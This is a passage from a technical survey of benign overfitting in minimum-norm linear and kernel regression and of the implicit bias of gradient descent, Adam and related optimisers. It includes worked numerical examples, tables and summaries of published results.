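Multiplying by $\tau$ turns this into ridge regression on the strong directions alone, with the penalty $\tau\|\beta_s\|^2$ added to the sum of squared errors. The survey calls this effect self-induced regularisation. It comes from the input distribution combined with the choice of the shortest fit.

The weak directions supply the spikes. Their contribution to the prediction at an input $x$ is

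$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\langle x_w,x_{i,w}\rangle .$$

Training input $i$ has an inner product of about $\tau$ with itself, so the sum there equals roughly the whole residual $r_i$. At a new input, each inner product is random, with mean zero and variance $\sum_{i>k}v_i^2$. If the residuals are mostly noise of variance $s^2$, the sum at the new input has variance of about $s^2\,n\sum_{i>k}v_i^2/\tau^2$. This variance is tiny when there are many similar weak directions.

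### The theorem on minimum-norm regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this argument into upper and lower bounds. They use two effective ranks, each of which measures how many directions the remaining variance spreads over:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}v_i}{v_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}v_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}v_i^2}.$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If one direction holds half of the remaining variance and a million others share the rest, $r_k$ is 2 and $R_k$ is about 4.

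The rank $r_k$ determines where to split strong from weak. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. Beyond that point no single direction stands out, so the weak directions behave like a ridge penalty. As long as $k^*$ is below a fixed fraction of $n$, the noise contributes an excess risk of order

$$s^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The term $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ noisy examples, which a model with only the strong directions would also have. The term $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error from the spikes, and it matches the variance calculated above. The lower bound on expected excess risk has the same form, so the noise is harmless only if both terms are small. If $k^*$ exceeds that fixed fraction of $n$, the expected excess risk is at least a constant multiple of $s^2$.

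The proof assumes that the principal components are independent after scaling, and that both they and the noise have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The constants are unspecified, so the formula gives only orders of magnitude.

For example, take 10 strong directions with variance 1, one million weak ones with variance $10^{-6}$ each, and $n=1000$. The total weak variance is $\tau=1$. For every $k$ below 10, $r_k$ is at most 11, while $r_{10}$ is one million, so $k^*=10$ for any reasonable $b$. Since $R_{10}$ is also one million, the noise costs

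$$s^2\left(\frac{10}{1000}+\frac{1000}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)=0.011\,s^2 ,$$

up to constants. Most of this is the cost of estimating ten coefficients. Fitting all 1,000 labels exactly adds only $0.001s^2$.

No other interpolating predictor could make that last part much smaller. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) studied the ideal interpolator, which is the exact fit with the lowest test error, chosen with knowledge of the true function. Even this predictor must fit the noise, and for Gaussian inputs in the example its expected excess risk is about $0.001s^2$. They showed that, under mild conditions, this unavoidable excess risk falls to zero as the number of features grows.

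### Keeping the signal

The ridge penalty from the weak directions also shrinks the signal. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) gives a bound on this loss that is much sharper than the one in the 2019 theorem. Up to constants, the excess risk from lost signal is at most

$$\left(\frac{\tau}{n}\right)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\beta_i^2}{v_i}+\sum_{i>k}v_i\beta_i^2 .$$

The first sum covers shrinkage of the strong coefficients. The second covers any signal in the weak directions, which the model essentially cannot learn. To keep the signal, the label must depend mainly on the strong directions, and the total weak variance must be small compared with $n$ times the variance of each strong direction that matters. In the example, with all the signal in the strong directions, the sharper bound on the loss is of order $10^{-6}\|\beta\|^2$, compared with $0.1\|\beta\|^2$ for the 2019 bound.

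Changing only the variance of the weak directions shows that the two conditions are separate. The figures below use the ridge approximation, which shrinks each strong coefficient by a factor of $n/(n+\tau)$.

| Variance of each weak direction | Total weak variance $\tau$ | Share of each strong coefficient kept | Squared signal lost | Excess risk from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | $0.011s^2$ |
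| 0.001 | 1,000 | 50% | 25% | $0.0035s^2$ |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1% | 98% | $0.001s^2$ |

In the last row, noise does even less harm than in the first, but the predictor is nearly useless because it fits all the training labels through the weak directions and outputs values near zero on new inputs. Muthukumar and colleagues describe this as the signal "bleeding" into other features. Methods that select only a few features avoid this, but they concentrate the noise in those features. To address both problems, Muthukumar and colleagues propose a hybrid method that first recovers a sparse signal, then fits what remains with many small coefficients.

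### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues classify learning methods by their expected test error as the number of training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if test error approaches the best possible error $R^*$. It is tempered if test error settles at a level above $R^*$ that is finite in regression, or better than random guessing in classification. It is catastrophic if test error diverges in regression, or ends up no better than random guessing in classification.

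The table gives an example of each, showing the excess risk due to noise in multiples of $s^2$.

| Interpolating method | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm fit, 10 strong and $n^2$ weak directions, $\tau=1$ | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | Benign |
| One nearest neighbour, constant true function | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tempered |
| Minimum-norm fit, isotropic inputs, $p=n+2$ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Catastrophic |

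The benign case extends the worked example by letting the number of weak directions grow as $n^2$. The catastrophic case follows from the isotropic formula, whose noise term is $s^2n/(p-n-1)$. If $p=n+2$, the model stays just past the interpolation threshold and its error grows in proportion to $n$.

The one-nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training input. With more data, that input gets closer to the new one, so the error from differences in the true function disappears. But the copied label still contains noise, which adds $s^2$ to the excess risk at any sample size. In classification with 10% of labels flipped at random, the rule is wrong when exactly one of the copied label and the new label is flipped, which happens 18% of the time. The best possible error is 10%. Averaging over a growing number of neighbours would remove the excess, but the rule would no longer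 interpolate.

Mallinar and colleagues found that neural networks trained to interpolation also overfit in a tempered way. They trained residual networks to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. As the training set grew, test error approached a level above the best possible error, and that level rose with the amount of label noise. A three-layer network trained on noisy labels failed to learn even a constant function of ten-dimensional inputs. The datasets were moderate in size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

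### Why a fixed number of dimensions makes it harder

In the table's benign example, the dimension grows with the number of training examples, but Mallinar and colleagues argue that a real task usually has a fixed dimension. Many of the results for fixed dimension concern kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of features. A kernel function gives the inner product of two inputs' features without computing the features themselves.

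Suppose the variances of the features follow a power law, $v_i=i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$. Then $r_k$ is about $k/(\alpha-1)$, so it reaches $bn$ when $k$ is about $b(\alpha-1)n$. The number of strong directions, $k^*$, therefore grows in proportion to $n$, and $k^*/n$ does not shrink as data are added. Using an approximation from statistical physics, Mallinar and colleagues calculated that the excess risk settles at $(\alpha-1)s^2$.

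For the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance between inputs, that formula gives an excess risk of $s^2/d$ in $d$ dimensions. The formula is only approximate. In one dimension, the fitted function approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, so it averages two labels with weights $t$ and $1-t$. The mean of $t^2+(1-t)^2$ over random positions between the points is 2/3, so the excess risk is $0.67s^2$ rather than $s^2$, though the overfitting is still tempered.

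With the Gaussian kernel, the variances fall faster than any power law, and exact fitting is catastrophic. Overfitting can still be benign for a fixed distribution, but only in a narrow range of cases. Under the 2019 theorem, a spectrum of the form $i^{-\alpha}(\ln(i+1))^{-\beta}$ gives benign overfitting only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, where the variances fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel with such a spectrum in finite dimension.

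Rakhlin and Zhai proved a negative result without that approximation in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018). They assumed a smooth true function on a ball of fixed odd dimension, an input density bounded above and away from zero, and noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With high probability, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator stays above a positive constant for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data. No single width both limits the effect of the noise and captures the pattern. In one dimension, a wide kernel gives nearly straight lines between noisy labels, while a very narrow one gives thin spikes at the labels but misses the pattern because the function is close to zero between them.

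*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a wider class of smooth interpolating functions. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order $m$, using $q$-th powers. The theorem covers every interpolating function whose norm is within a factor $\gamma$ of the smallest possible, provided $m$ lies between $d/q$ and $1.5d/q$. It assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region with density bounded above and away from zero, that the best predictor is smooth, and that label noise is present everywhere and has Gaussian-like tails. For large enough samples, the excess risk then stays above a positive constant with high probability.

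The proof depends on the distance between neighbouring training inputs, which is roughly $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions. A function with a nearly minimal norm cannot have spikes much narrower than that, so each noisy label distorts the function over a region with a volume of order $1/n$. A constant fraction of the inputs are both noisy and well separated, so together their regions cover a constant share of the space.

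This argument does not rule out benign interpolation with much sharper spikes. Its lower bound is proportional to $\gamma^{-qd/(mq-d)}$, where $\gamma$ is the allowed multiple of the minimum norm. When $d=3$ and $m=q=2$, the bound scales as $\gamma^{-6}$, so allowing ten times the minimum norm makes it a million times weaker. The singular kernel smoother can overfit benignly in fixed dimension without contradicting these theorems, which show that the smoothest exact fit by these measures does not.

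If dimension grows along with the data, kernel interpolation can succeed. The 2021 survey gives a bound for kernels based on inner products, applied to inputs with independent coordinates. When $n$ is between $d^{\,j}$ and $d^{\,j+1}$, the variance due to noise is at most of order

$$s^2\left(\frac{d^{\,j}}{n}+\frac{n}{d^{\,j+1}}\right).$$

Polynomials of degree up to $j$ act as the strong directions, and higher-degree polynomials absorb the noise. With $d=100$ and $n=1000$, both terms of the bound are 0.1. Near $n=100$ or $n=10{,}000$, one term is close to 1, and the bound no longer guarantees that the noise is harmless.

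### Other norms and less Gaussian data

Most of this theory concerns the Euclidean norm, which suits plain gradient descent. Other optimisers can favour exact fits that are small in a different norm. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that, in some regimes, Adam selects the exact fit whose largest coefficient is smallest.

They proved that benign overfitting can occur for every $\ell_q$ norm, $(\sum_j|\beta_j|^q)^{1/q}$, with $q>1$, including the largest-coefficient norm as the limit. Their inputs need not be Gaussian, but the coordinates must be independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For $N$ weak inputs of variance $v$, with the signal in a relatively small number of strong inputs, the main conditions are

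$$Nv\ll n\ll N\quad\text{(Euclidean)},\qquad N^2v\ll n\ll N\quad\text{(largest coefficient)}.$$

In the million-direction example, $Nv$ is 1, well below 1,000, but $N^2v$ is one million. To meet the condition for the largest-coefficient norm, the weak inputs would need variances far below $10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. These conditions are sufficient, so a fit that violates one is not necessarily harmful, but they show that data can suit one norm much better than another.

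The $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute coefficients, behaves differently. Earlier work proved benign overfitting for it with Gaussian inputs. But Barzilai and Shamir found that with inputs that take only the values $+c$ and $-c$, and suitable noise, the excess risk can grow at least as fast as $s^2\log n$, with constant probability. So a result for Gaussian inputs may not hold for other inputs, even if they are bounded and independent.

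In *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) prove upper bounds for all finite $q$ above 1 in three settings. One setting requires only mild conditions on the moments of the data, which allows heavier tails. They also stress that the signal must line up with the strong directions.

Data with a few shared factors and many separate sources of small measurement error might come close to meeting these conditions. Gene-expression studies, for example, can measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. The 2019 theorem covers an idealised version, in which the main variances decay exponentially and every input has a little independent noise added. Overfitting is then benign if the dimension grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$, though not exponentially small.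 Real measurement errors are often correlated or unequal, which lowers the effective rank. Raw CIFAR-10 pixels are a poor match, since each image has only 3,072 values and the training set has 50,000 images. A network could have far more internal features, but they may not be independent or have enough weak directions of similar variance.

### When the exceptions are worth memorising

In the cases so far, fitting an unpredictable label has been at best harmless, but sometimes it is part of the task. Most English verbs form the past tense by a rule, as in "jumped", but a speaker also has to remember exceptions such as "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem.

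Inputs are Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label is $+1$ or $-1$ according to a fixed linear rule, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it is a random sign, called a fact. The learner does not know which labels are facts, so the data look exactly like rule-based labels with a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ flipped. The model is scored on applying the rule to new inputs and, unlike with ordinary label noise, on returning the stored label when a fact's input comes up again.

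A linear classifier cannot do both well, because facts have nothing to do with the rule. Kernel regression can. In the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, only two numbers describing the kernel matter. One, $\mu_1^2$, is the strength of its linear part, which learns the rule. The other, $\mu_\star^2$, is the strength of its nonlinear part, which stores the facts. For squared loss, the explicit ridge penalty that gives the best predictions on new inputs is

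$$\lambda_{\text{opt}}=c_\varepsilon\,\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad c_\varepsilon=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1,$$

or zero if $\mu_\star^2$ is larger than $c_\varepsilon\,\mu_1^2$. The nonlinear part replaces explicit regularisation one for one, just as the weak directions did in linear regression. When the two terms cancel, the best penalty is zero, so the model memorises every fact and still applies the rule as well as any kernel with tuned ridge could.

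With 10% facts, the balance requires $\mu_\star^2$ to be 0.94 times $\mu_1^2$. The ratio is 0.36 for the kernel of a very wide random-feature network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and 0.09 for one with the smoother error function. Both kernels can memorise all the facts if the penalty is close to zero, but they then apply the rule less well than they could. The ReLU kernel comes closer to doing both. With about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best error on the rule with squared loss is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

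The relative gap widens with more data. Farné and colleagues showed that with squared loss, the error on the rule falls as $(n/d)^{-1/2}$ for every kernel and penalty, while the best possible error falls as $(n/d)^{-1}$. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the error with squared loss, but quarters the best possible error. Their numerical results suggest the same slow rate for hinge loss, which support vector machines use. They leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate while memorising the facts.

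They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images. The rule was telling cats from dogs, and the facts were automobiles with random labels, which made up 20% of the training set. Fixed kernels showed a trade-off similar to the one in theory, while deeper networks that learned their own features recalled the facts and generalised better. However, the image task may be easier in one respect, because a network can recognise an automobile and treat it separately, whereas nothing about an input in the theoretical model reveals that its label is a fact.

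## Which interpolating predictor gradient descent selects

The theory of benign overfitting concerns particular exact fits, usually the one with the smallest norm. It applies to a trained model only if training reaches that fit or one close to it. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero provably converges to the smallest-norm fit. With other losses, models or optimisers, training may reach a different fit. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some exact fits rather than others without an explicit penalty.

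### Linear regression: the nearest exact fit

For a linear model $w^\top x$ with squared loss, gradient descent from a starting point $w_0$ follows the rule

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-w_t^\top x_i\big)\,x_i .$$

Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Overparameterization and generalization error*, sketch the standard argument for where this ends up. In full it has three steps:

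1. Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so $w_t-w_0$ always lies in their span. Any part of $w_0$ at right angles to all the inputs never changes.
2. If an exact fit exists and the step size is small enough for convergence, the limit $\hat w$ fits every label.
3. Let $v$ be any other exact fit. Since $v$ and $\hat w$ make the same predictions on the training inputs, $v-\hat w$ is at right angles to every input, and therefore to $\hat w-w_0$. By Pythagoras,

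$$\|v-w_0\|^2=\|v-\hat w\|^2+\|\hat w-w_0\|^2 .$$

So $\hat w$ is closer to the starting point $w_0$ than any other exact fit. If $w_0=0$, $\hat w$ is the minimum-norm interpolator. The step size affects only how fast training reaches $\hat w$. Momentum and minibatches also keep the updates within the span, so they lead to the same fit.

Suppose the only training example is $x=(1,2)$ with label 5. An exact fit must satisfy

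$$w_1+2w_2=5 .$$

From (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2). From (3, 0), it moves in the same direction and stops at (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions fit the example, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1 and 3.4. The exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 2.5), with a sum of 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2). Gradient descent reaches it only from certain starting points, such as (−1.25, 0).

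The same rule determines which of the cubics that fit the three-point example training selects. The three inputs do not constrain the difference between the coefficients of $x^3$ and $x$, so that difference keeps its initial value. If all coefficients start at zero, training selects $c=0.5$, with a test error of 0.386. If the coefficient of $x^3$ starts at 19 and the others at zero, training selects the table's cubic with $c=10$, with a test error of 7.986.

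### Classification: the widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, where $u=y\,w^\top x$ and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. This loss is never zero. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The predicted class depends only on the direction of $w$.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training input:

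$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

The reason lies in the gradient. Once an example is well classified, its contribution shrinks like $e^{-u}$. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest $u$ come to dominate, and the weights increasingly become a combination of these examples alone. After $t$ steps,

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

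where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The starting point and the step size, if it is small enough, affect only $\rho(t)$. Their influence on the direction therefore fades, whereas with squared loss the influence of the starting point is permanent.

The starting point's influence fades very slowly, however. For example, a model trained on the single input (1, 2) with label +1 has the maximum-margin direction (1, 2). If the weights start at (3, 0), their component at right angles to this direction is (2.4, −1.2) and never changes. With a step size of 0.2, their component along it grows to about $\tfrac15\log t$ times (1, 2) after $t$ steps. The angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction is 63° at the start, about 24° after a million steps, when the loss is about $10^{-6}$, and still 12° after a trillion. In general, the loss falls as $1/t$, but the error in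 direction falls only as $1/\log t$.

The margin can therefore keep widening long after training accuracy reaches 100%. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects this to generalisation through standard bounds, which guarantee a lower error rate when the margin is larger. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out examples can rise. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies a held-out example, the growing weights increase the loss on that example in proportion to $\log t$.

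Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. The experiment is weaker evidence for training well past a perfect fit, because nearly all the improvement came earlier. At epoch 400, when 0.07% of training images were still misclassified, validation error was already 9.1%. Validation error fell only from 8.92% to 8.9% between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when training error was zero.

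The result also depends on the tail of the loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and to a large family of losses. They also showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails, such as those that shrink only as a power of $u$.

### Diagonal linear networks: the same functions, different geometry

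Gradient descent finds the nearest exact fit in terms of the parameters it adjusts. If the same linear function is written with different parameters, training can select a different fit. The simplest example is the diagonal linear network, which replaces each coefficient by a difference of squares:

$$\beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2,\qquad u_i=v_i=\alpha\ \text{ at the start.}$$

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the initialisation scale $\alpha$ determines which exact fit training reaches. This is true even though, for every $\alpha$, the network starts from $\beta=0$ and can express all linear functions and no others.

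For a single training example, this takes only a few lines. Let $r$ be the label minus the current prediction, and let the step size shrink toward zero, a limit called gradient flow. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=4r\,x_i\,u_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=-4r\,x_i\,v_i .$$

Each parameter changes in proportion to its own size, so $u_i$ and $v_i$ equal $\alpha$ times the exponential of plus or minus $x_i$ times a shared quantity. The coefficient is then

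$$\beta_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(z\,x_i),$$

where $z$ increases during training until the example is fitted. In the worked equation, $\beta_1=2\alpha^2\sinh z$ and $\beta_2=2\alpha^2\sinh 2z$, and $z$ must satisfy $\beta_1+2\beta_2=5$.

| Initialisation scale $\alpha$ | Selected fit $(\beta_1,\beta_2)$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.423) |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) |

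With a large $\alpha$, a small $z$ is enough to fit the data. The hyperbolic sine is nearly linear for small $z$, so the coefficients stay proportional to the inputs, as in ordinary linear regression. With a small $\alpha$, $z$ has to be large, where the hyperbolic sine grows exponentially, so the coefficient with the larger input gets almost all the weight. The solution approaches the Euclidean minimum-norm fit (1, 2) as $\alpha$ grows and the sparse fit (0, 2.5) as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

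For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it selects the exact fit that minimises

$$\sum_i\alpha^2\,q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

When the coefficients are small compared with $\alpha^2$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so the selected fit is close to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. When they are large, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the selected fit approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The first limit corresponds to lazy training and the second to feature learning.

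Getting close to the sparse limit can require an extremely small $\alpha$. In the worked equation, $\alpha\approx0.006$ brings $\beta_1$ down to 0.01. If the equation were $\beta_1+1.1\beta_2=5$, with nearly equal inputs, reaching the same $\beta_1$ would require $\alpha\approx5\times10^{-15}$. Woodworth and colleagues found that $\alpha$ must be exponentially small for some problems, whereas a moderately large $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the Euclidean limit. Training from a small $\alpha$ is also slow, because it starts near the point where all parameters are zero and the gradient vanishes. In a deeper model, where a difference of cubes or higher powers replaces the difference of squares, the limits stay the same but $\alpha$ no longer has to be exponentially small.

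The scale of the initialisation matters most when the target is sparse. If only $k$ of $d$ independent Gaussian inputs affect the label, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients needs on the order of $k\log d$ examples to predict well, while the Euclidean minimum-norm fit needs on the order of $d$. The relative size of the layers at initialisation also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) reports that, in a version of the network that multiplies two layers of weights, starting with one layer much larger than the other pushes the selected fit toward the Euclidean minimum-norm fit. On a sparse target, balanced layers gave the lowest test error.

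In linear regression, gradient descent picks the exact fit whose parameters are nearest their starting values. Woodworth and colleagues found that for this simple network, whose parameters are $u$ and $v$, the same rule holds in both limits but not in between.

### What is known about networks with ReLU units

For nonlinear classifiers, some theorems show that training reaches an exact fit, and others describe which exact fit it reaches. In *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021) studied networks with smoothed ReLU units and fixed output weights. They proved that gradient descent drives the loss to zero once the loss is small enough. If the data form four suitably separated clusters and the network is wide enough, one step from a random start makes the loss small enough. They also review earlier work by Ji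 and Telgarsky, which showed that the parameters of deep ReLU networks settle into a fixed direction if the loss starts small.

Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work suggesting that this direction often maximises the margin for a given length of the whole parameter vector. But it is generally unclear what a short parameter vector implies about the function a nonlinear network computes, and many different solutions can be equally short.

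Regression is difficult even for a single ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(w^\top x,0)$. An example contributes nothing to the gradient when $w^\top x$ is negative, so each step of gradient descent is a step of linear regression on only the active examples, those with positive $w^\top x$. The set of active examples can change during training. Once it stops changing, the nearest-fit rule applies to that set, with the weights at that time as the starting point.

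*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the two extreme cases. Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow selects the minimum-norm solution if the training inputs are exactly orthogonal. Vardi and Shamir showed with a dataset of three examples that no such rule holds in general.

Lai and colleagues studied random inputs in very high dimension, which are nearly orthogonal to one another. They trained models with one or two ReLU units, starting from small weights that made every example active. The effective ranks $r_0$ and $R_0$ of the inputs had to exceed large multiples of $n^{1.5}$ and $n^2$, respectively. In the single-unit model, the first step permanently deactivates the examples with negative labels, and the unit then fits the positive labels by linear regression. With two units of opposite sign, one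 fits the positive labels and the other the negative ones.

The result is close to the minimum-norm solution but not equal to it, because the first step pushes the inactive examples further below zero than necessary. The distance between the two solutions is of order $\sqrt{n/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is now the total variance of all the inputs. This distance is small, but the length of the minimum-norm solution is of the same order when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the labels are of ordinary size. If both signs of label are common, the relative difference need not shrink as the dimension grows.

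This simple description does not hold in moderate dimension. With 10 examples in 50 dimensions and random starting weights, Lai and colleagues found that a single unit ended up at a minimum-norm linear fit to only some of the examples, and which ones depended on the starting weights. Even in 2,000 dimensions, a two-unit model with random starting weights failed to fit all the examples, because some that started inactive stayed inactive.

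### Other optimisers measure distance differently

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Other optimisers effectively use a different measure of length, so they can select different fits even for a linear model. The table shows three rules applied to the worked equation, starting from (0, 0) with small steps.

| Update rule | Selected fit | Quantity minimised |
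|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Euclidean norm |
| Change only the weight with the largest gradient | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute values |
| Change every weight by the same amount, using only the gradient's sign | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute value |

The match is this close only because there is a single equation. With several equations, the last two rules can fail to find the fit with the smallest norm, because the fit they reach may depend on the optimisation path.

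Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its first step is close to the sign rule in the table. Soudry and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on a small two-dimensional classification problem with one input on a much larger scale than the other. Both methods classified every training example correctly. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin separator, with or without momentum, but Adam's separator still had a different direction after two million epochs. Soudry and colleagues also cite a result showing that the final direction of AdaGrad, a related method, can depend on the starting point and step size.

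### Step size, minibatch noise and the memory of initialisation

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that the weights in logistic regression still approach the maximum-margin direction at the edge of stability, where steps are so large that the loss does not fall steadily.

Step size matters more once parameters multiply each other. Consider fitting $ab=1$ by gradient descent on $(ab-1)^2$. Gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so an initial imbalance between the two parameters is permanent. A real step of size $\eta$ instead multiplies the imbalance by

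$$1-\eta^2g^2,\qquad g=2(ab-1).$$

Each ordinary step therefore reduces the imbalance in proportion to $\eta^2$, but only while the error is nonzero. Minibatch noise adds to this effect. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, reduces the imbalance faster, in proportion to $\eta$.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, looked for the same effects in residual networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the scale of the random starting weights 25-fold and measured how much the final test accuracy changed. With plain SGD, a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, a nine-layer network reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest.

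With the same learning rate and number of epochs, the range was only 4.3 percentage points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at once.

Das and colleagues propose that, for plain SGD, the dependence fades according to $K\eta^2/b$, where $K$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the batch size. The table compares this quantity with their results for the nine-layer network. The calculated values don't account for the gradual decay of the learning rate, and they assume 300 epochs except where stated.

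| Batch size | Initial learning rate | $K\eta^2/b$ | Range of test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001, for 5,000 epochs | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 470 | 4.5 |

This explains why training about 17 times longer had almost no effect, while raising the learning rate 100-fold had a large one. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, also helped once the learning rate was high enough. Strong weight decay with a learning rate of 0.01 cut the range to 0.3 points. A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images cut the range to zero and gave the best test accuracy, 94.2%.

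These experiments show that the rest of the training recipe can compensate for a bad initialisation. They provide less evidence about which function each recipe selects, since two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. The networks also used batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of a layer's weight scale on the output. Larger starting weights then mainly make each step smaller relative to the weights. Part of the apparent lasting effect of the initialisation may therefore come from a lower effective learning rate.

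### Do flat minima generalise better?

A popular explanation for the benefit of large steps and small batches is that they lead to flat minima, where the training loss rises only slowly as the parameters move away. The intuition is that the test loss is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly at a flat minimum. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017), Keskar and colleagues supported this with experiments in which large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

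Large steps favour flat minima because gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. Near such a minimum, each step overshoots by more than the last. In the example $ab=1$, the largest curvature at an exact fit is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). A step size of 0.05 allows curvature up to 40, so training can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

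Researchers disagree about whether flatness improves predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) objects that two solutions can differ enormously in curvature yet compute exactly the same function, and so have identical test errors. In a ReLU network, for example, one can multiply the weights into a unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without changing the function.

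A measure of sharpness that is unaffected by such rescaling avoids this objection, but another arises in linear regression. With squared loss, the curvature depends only on the inputs, so it is the same at every exact fit. The loss is therefore equally flat at the cubics with $c=0.5$ and $c=10$, but the second has about 20 times the test error, so flatness cannot explain why training selects the first.

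Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat regions, and it improved accuracy on many image tasks. This result supports defenders of flat minima and makes flatness a useful guide in some networks. But the method also changes other aspects of training, so the result does not show that flatness caused the improvement.

### A perfect fit that predicts almost nothing

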